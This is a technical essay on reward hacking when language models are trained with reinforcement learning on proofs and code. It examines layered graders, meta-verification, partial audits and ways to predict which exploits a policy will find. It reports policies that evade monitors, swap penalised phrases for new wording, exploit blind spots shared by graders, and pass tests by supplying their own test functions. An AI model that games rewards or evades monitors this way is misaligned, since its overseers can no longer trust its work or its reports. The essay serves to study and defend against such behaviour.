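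A team that uses Lean to settle disputes can easily check which axioms a proof depends on by adding one line of code, `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. But this check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, a proof that there are no unlucky numbers would pass even if it relied on the formal statement rounding the fraction down.

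## Can audit findings be built into the reward without being gamed in turn?

Suppose an audit finds that a policy writes "it can be shown" in place of the hard part of a proof. The team could deduct points for the phrase, tell the grader to look for missing steps, or add another grader to catch them. Each change may help, but it also makes the detector part of the reward, so the policy learns whatever satisfies the detector.

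### Training against a detector

Suppose a quarter of the policy's high-scoring proofs skip a step the argument depends on, and most of those contain the phrase. After a few hundred updates with a penalty on the phrase, it has almost disappeared. The policy may have learned to prove the difficult steps, or it may have learned to write "clearly" instead. The phrase count would fall in both cases, so the team can no longer use it to estimate how many proofs have gaps.

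To find out whether a penalty based on audit findings has improved the proofs, the team needs a check that has no influence on training. For example, experts could mark proofs from before and after the penalty was added, without knowing what it targeted. If a quarter of the high-scoring proofs had gaps before and a quarter still do, the penalty changed only the wording. Using the experts' marks to compute rewards, filter training data or choose between checkpoints would favour policies whose errors the experts miss.

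Even a detector that catches most exploits can leave them profitable. Let *a* be the reward for an accepted answer, *b* the reward for an ordinary failure, and *c* the reward for a caught exploit. If the detector catches a share *d* of exploits, an exploit earns on average

(1 − *d*)*a* + *dc*.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used several programming tasks for training. In one of them, an undetected exploit receives a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure receives 0.5. If a detector caught 90% of exploits and scored them as ordinary failures, an exploit would still receive 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, so a policy that couldn't solve a problem would gain by cheating. To remove that incentive, a caught exploit has to score below about 0.17.

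The task comes from earlier experiments in which a small model could pass by supplying its own test function. The experimenters used monitors to spot such solutions and penalised or discarded the flagged ones. One monitor was a language model and another a probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In the runs where cheating spread anyway, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish, while in the other runs it barely fell, or it rose. In one failed run, the solutions grew to over 1,000 tokens on average, and the language model was poor at judging long solutions.

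This suggests that the policy learned to evade the monitors, but there were too few runs to be sure. Training against a monitor can also work. With a penalty based on the probe, the cheating rate stayed at almost zero in every run, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate.

### MiniMax-M3's layered grader

After the M2 run ended in reward hacking, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the training grader for M3. They made it their priority to accept few wrong proofs, even at the cost of rejecting more correct ones. Every proof goes through four layers:

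1. **Filter.** Simple rules give a zero to empty proofs, repeated boilerplate, unfinished thinking and anything over a length limit. No grader reads these.
2. **Normalise.** An external language model strips stock openings, step headings and verification sections.
3. **Grade.** Three graders mark the result separately. Two have a rubric, and the third looks for errors without one.
4. **Take the lowest mark.** This becomes the reward.

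Training then skips any group of proofs whose marks vary too little.

The first two layers target changes in style like those in the M2 run, but they would do little about missing mathematics. A limit on visible length, for instance, would not have caught the M2 coin proof, because it was short.

Normalising also makes another model part of the reward. If that model fills a gap in a proof while tidying the text, training reinforces leaving such gaps. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

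The graders therefore have to catch any skipped step. Chen and colleagues argue that at least one of the three will usually examine a step that another passes over. They could have tested this with little effort by running the new grader on the 30 high-scoring proofs from the M2 audit, but they don't report doing so.

### How much the lowest mark helps

Suppose each of three graders accepts 10% of wrong proofs and 90% of right ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong proof with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, and a right one with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. Requiring all three to accept a proof therefore rejects nearly all the wrong proofs, but also about 27% of the right ones.

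Now suppose that 5% of wrong proofs contain a kind of error that all three graders miss, which accounts for half of each grader's false positives. Using the lowest mark would then still let through about 5% of wrong proofs, 50 times as many as if the graders made mistakes independently. The table shows both cases for hard problems on which 5% of the policy's proofs are right, assuming for simplicity that the graders reject right proofs independently.

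| | One grader | Lowest of three, independent errors | Lowest of three, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proofs accepted | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Right proofs accepted | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| Correct among accepted | 32% | 97% | 43% |

The three graders for M3 are unlikely to be completely independent. In their blog post, Chen and colleagues describe a "two-model setup" for them, so at least two presumably use the same model. The two graders with a rubric also share any faults in it.

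The 5% is only a starting point, because training rewards proofs that fall into the shared blind spot. Strict grading can strengthen this effect. If eight of 16 proofs get full marks and the rest get zero, each accepted proof has an advantage of 1. If only one gets full marks, its advantage is about 3.9. So the rare wrong proof that all three graders accept on a hard problem is reinforced very strongly.

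The rule about score variation doesn't prevent this. A group with one 7 and fifteen zeros has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the rule probably doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues call the threshold small but don't publish its value.

### What the M3 grader cost, and what MiniMax measured

The pipeline uses a lot of compute, and Chen and colleagues write that it "noticeably slows training". A proof that passes the filter needs at least one call to the normalising model and three to the graders. A batch the size of QED-Nano's would need up to 4,096 calls to large models per update. According to the paper, each proof takes between a few seconds and tens of seconds.

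To make grading cheaper after training, the team trained another model to imitate the layered grader in a fraction of a second. It learned from the written analysis of whichever grader had given the lowest mark. Naming the same errors as that analysis determined 70% of its reward, and reaching a similar verdict determined the other 30%. If a grader had rejected a correct proof over an invented error, the new model was therefore rewarded for reporting the same error.

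Chen and colleagues published false-positive rates from early and late in the M2 run but none for M3, so we can't tell from them whether the M3 grader reduced false positives.

Their main evidence is an expert review of M3's final proofs for 12 competition problems. Nine of these proofs had full marks, and the experts found all nine complete and correct. With only nine proofs, the true error rate could be as high as 28% (the 95% upper limit). More importantly, unlike ordinary training proofs, these came from a search in which M3 produced 32 candidates per problem, graded each four times, revised the promising ones for up to ten rounds, and picked a winner. Wrong proofs could have been common in training and still been filtered out by this search.

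M3 also scored 67.4 on IMO-ProofBench, a collection of proof problems, without any search. GPT-5.4 marked the proofs. The score would be better evidence if Chen and colleagues had also reported the score before proof training. They don't name the external models in the training grader either, so GPT-5.4 may have been one of them. The layers may well have worked, but the published results don't show how well.

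### DeepSeek's check on the grader's objections

Shao and colleagues noticed a different weakness while training their grader to match experts' scores. If an expert gave a flawed proof 0.5, the grader earned full reward for answering 0.5, even if it had invented the error it described.

Their remedy, meta-verification, uses another model to check whether the errors named in an assessment exist and justify the score. Experts first rated a set of assessments, and the team trained the meta-verifier to predict their ratings. The grader's reward then became

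*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*<sub>meta</sub>,

where *s*′ is the grader's score, *s* is the expert's, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If the grader matches the expert but invents its objection, *R*<sub>meta</sub> should be 0, and so is the reward.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the grader's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so the grader might have learned to write objections that the meta-verifier rates highly even when they are wrong. Expert ratings of the same assessments would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report any.

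Meta-verification mainly prevents rejections for invented reasons. When a grader overlooks an error and approves a wrong proof, there is no objection to check.

Shao and colleagues grade each new proof several times to catch overlooked errors, and use meta-verification to confirm the errors reported. If enough assessments with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no assessment finds a real error, it gets full marks. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. It then retrains the grader on the resulting labels so that the grader can keep up as the policy's errors become harder to find.

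If one assessment has a 20% chance of finding an error, 16 independent ones have a 97% chance that at least one will find it. If the grader can't detect that kind of error, extra assessments don't help, and the procedure labels the wrong proof as correct. Retraining on that label would reinforce the blind spot. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

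Training also rewards the policy for assessing its own proof honestly. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. The policy receives the self-assessment part only if its assessment predicts the grader's score and passes the meta-verifier's check. The table shows the reward a wrong proof can receive.

| Grader's score | Policy's assessment of its own proof | Reward |
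|---|---|---|
| 0 | Admits the error and predicts 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims the proof is correct | 0 |
| 1 | Admits the error and predicts 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Claims the proof is correct | 1, if the meta-verifier is fooled too |

If the grader detects an error in the proof, the policy gets more reward for admitting it. If the grader misses the error, the policy gets more reward for claiming that the proof is correct, so the bonus discourages false claims only to the extent that the grader is reliable.

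### Comparing the two approaches

| | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grading during training | Three external graders, of which the lowest mark counts | The team's own grader, which it retrains between rounds |
| Main protection | One lenient grader can't give a high reward alone | Checks for invented errors and retraining on new proofs |
| Main weakness | Shared blind spots, and one mistaken objection can sink a correct proof | Wrong labels can pass into the next grader |
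| False-positive rate during training | Not published | Not published |
| Expert review of final proofs | Two contests | Three contests and IMO-ProofBench |

Chen and colleagues explain that they didn't follow DeepSeek's route because their models weren't yet good enough at checking proofs. Using external graders avoided that problem. DeepSeek's approach needs more expert work at the start, since people have to mark both proofs and assessments of those proofs.

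After extensive search, both systems produced final proofs that experts judged correct. Neither team compared its policy with one trained the same way without the safeguard, so the expert reviews don't show how much the safeguard contributed.

M3's reward could also be combined with meta-verification. Because M3 takes the lowest mark, a single false objection can lower the reward, and meta-verification looks for false objections. Suppose it overturns half of the mistaken rejections in the earlier example, so each grader accepts 95% of correct proofs instead of 90%. The lowest of three independent marks would then accept 86% instead of 73%. If meta-verification also wrongly overturned 5% of the justified rejections, acceptance of wrong proofs would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. That seems a good trade, though nobody has published a test of it.

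### Auditing some of the accepted proofs

Running every proof through several graders takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues study an arrangement that needs less, in which a weak check scores every answer and a stronger one re-checks only some of the accepted answers. The penalty for a caught exploit must then be large enough to offset the reward from exploits that go undetected.

The simplest version checks each accepted answer with probability *p*. If *c* is the reward an exploit should earn on average, a caught one receives

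*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*.

With *a* = 1, *c* = 0 and *p* = 0.1, a caught exploit earns −9. The other nine in ten go undetected and earn 1 each, so the average is 0, the same as for an honest failure.

This balance can fail in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has 16 answers: four exploits with a reward of 1 and twelve honest failures with a reward of 0. If the audit misses all four exploits, each has an advantage of 1.73. If it catches one, that exploit's reward drops to −9 and its advantage to about −3.8, while the other three exploits still get about +0.6. The −9 increases the standard deviation, which cancels most of the effect of the larger penalty. Averaged over all possible audits, an exploit's advantage is still about +0.9, so training continues to encourage exploits.

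Li and colleagues therefore favour another design, which has three parts:

- It audits all the accepted answers to a problem together.
- It starts with the problems that have the fewest accepted answers, because an exploit has the largest advantage there, and continues until it has used up its budget.
- It gives a caught exploit 2*b* − *a*, which is −1 if acceptance earns 1 and failure earns 0.

If a group of four proofs receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the 1 went to an exploit, the exploit has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Changing the 1 to −1 reverses the signs of these advantages. Changing it to 0 would make all four rewards equal, so the policy would learn nothing from the group, while exploits in other groups would still be rewarded.

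They tested this on programming problems and on a number puzzle where the model can cheat by changing the target. Training started from models that already cheated in about a quarter of their answers. On the programming problems, with about a third of the accepted answers audited, cheating almost vanished within ten updates in all three runs. With random selection and the same penalty and budget, the models cheated in 36% to 56% of their answers. Random selection also used about twice as many strong checks, since there were more accepted answers to audit.

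On the number puzzle, the formula with 1/*p* also brought cheating below 1%, but only with a target harsher than the failure reward and without division by the standard deviation. In one run with the failure reward as the target, almost 15% of late answers were still exploits. Even with the harsher target, the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than those trained with the favoured design, probably because the rare, very large penalties made the updates too erratic.

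The audit budget also matters. On the programming problems, Li and colleagues' favoured design worked in both runs when they audited 20% of accepted answers, but it failed in both when they audited only 10%, with at least 40% of answers late in training still exploits.

These results come from code and number puzzles, where the strong check is a reliable program. For proofs, the strong check would have to be a person or a better grader. If a grader accepts 14% of 1,024 proofs, auditing a third of the accepted ones means checking about 47 per update. At hundreds of dollars per proof, experts would cost thousands of dollars per update. A language model would be affordable, but it has blind spots, and Li and colleagues warn that an imperfect strong check would push the policy towards its blind spots. Such a check would also penalise valid but unusual proofs that it misjudged.

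### Finding weaknesses before training

A team can also look for weaknesses before the policy exploits them. V and Gandhudi tried to predict what kind of failure a flawed verifier would cause in their access-control task, where a program can check the model's reasons exactly. They measured how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations. They also used a short pilot run to measure how often all explanations earned the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

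One of V and Gandhudi's verifiers checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to justify the decision. It ranked 21% of test pairs wrongly and tended to score explanations too high, because it didn't penalise irrelevant facts. As they expected, the model learned to cite almost everything. At the end of training, the verifier gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.94, while their true quality had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. A language-model judge that rarely misranked explanations did no measurable harm.

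The type of failure was easier to predict than its size. On a second software implementation, the generous verifier lowered quality in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But quality fell by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

If a team has to choose, V and Gandhudi recommend a verifier that is too harsh over one that is too generous, which supports MiniMax's priority. But adding 15% random noise to the detection of cited facts made the verifier underrate explanations, and the final quality was about as low as with the generous verifier.

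For proofs, a team could run a similar test on pairs of expert-marked proofs of the same problem. The pairs should include proofs with padding, skipped steps and false lemmas, since a grader may rank ordinary proofs well and still fail on these.

Knowing that a grader has several weaknesses doesn't show which one the policy will find. Lyu and colleagues predict this from how often a pattern earns reward at the start of training. They call this its exposure:

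exposure = responses per update × share with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it.

With 256 responses per update, a trick that appears in 1% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards. A trick that appears in 4% and passes 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the policy should exploit the more frequent trick first.

In the main experiments, the policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and the first exploit to appear had the highest exposure in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. Before six further runs, the researchers recorded predictions of which exploit would appear first and roughly when, and they were right on both counts in every run. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where few other answers earned a reward.

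The method depends on knowing the possible exploits in advance. Lyu and colleagues used 14 simple patterns, such as a lone brace or a bare claim of correctness, on problems with whole-number answers. The small model produced these patterns so rarely on its own that the researchers had to fine-tune it to use them. In proofs, the most important exploit may be a plausible but false lemma that differs from problem to problem, and it's harder to measure how often a policy writes such lemmas.

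They also tested what happens after a team blocks one exploit. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one known pattern and predicted which pattern would emerge first instead. Three of the four predictions were right. In the two runs where the blocked pattern had originally emerged first, another took its place after a delay of only 10 updates in one run and 20 in the other. A team that patches its grader therefore has to repeat the measurement with the patch in place. It also has to keep checking during training, because exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often later took over.
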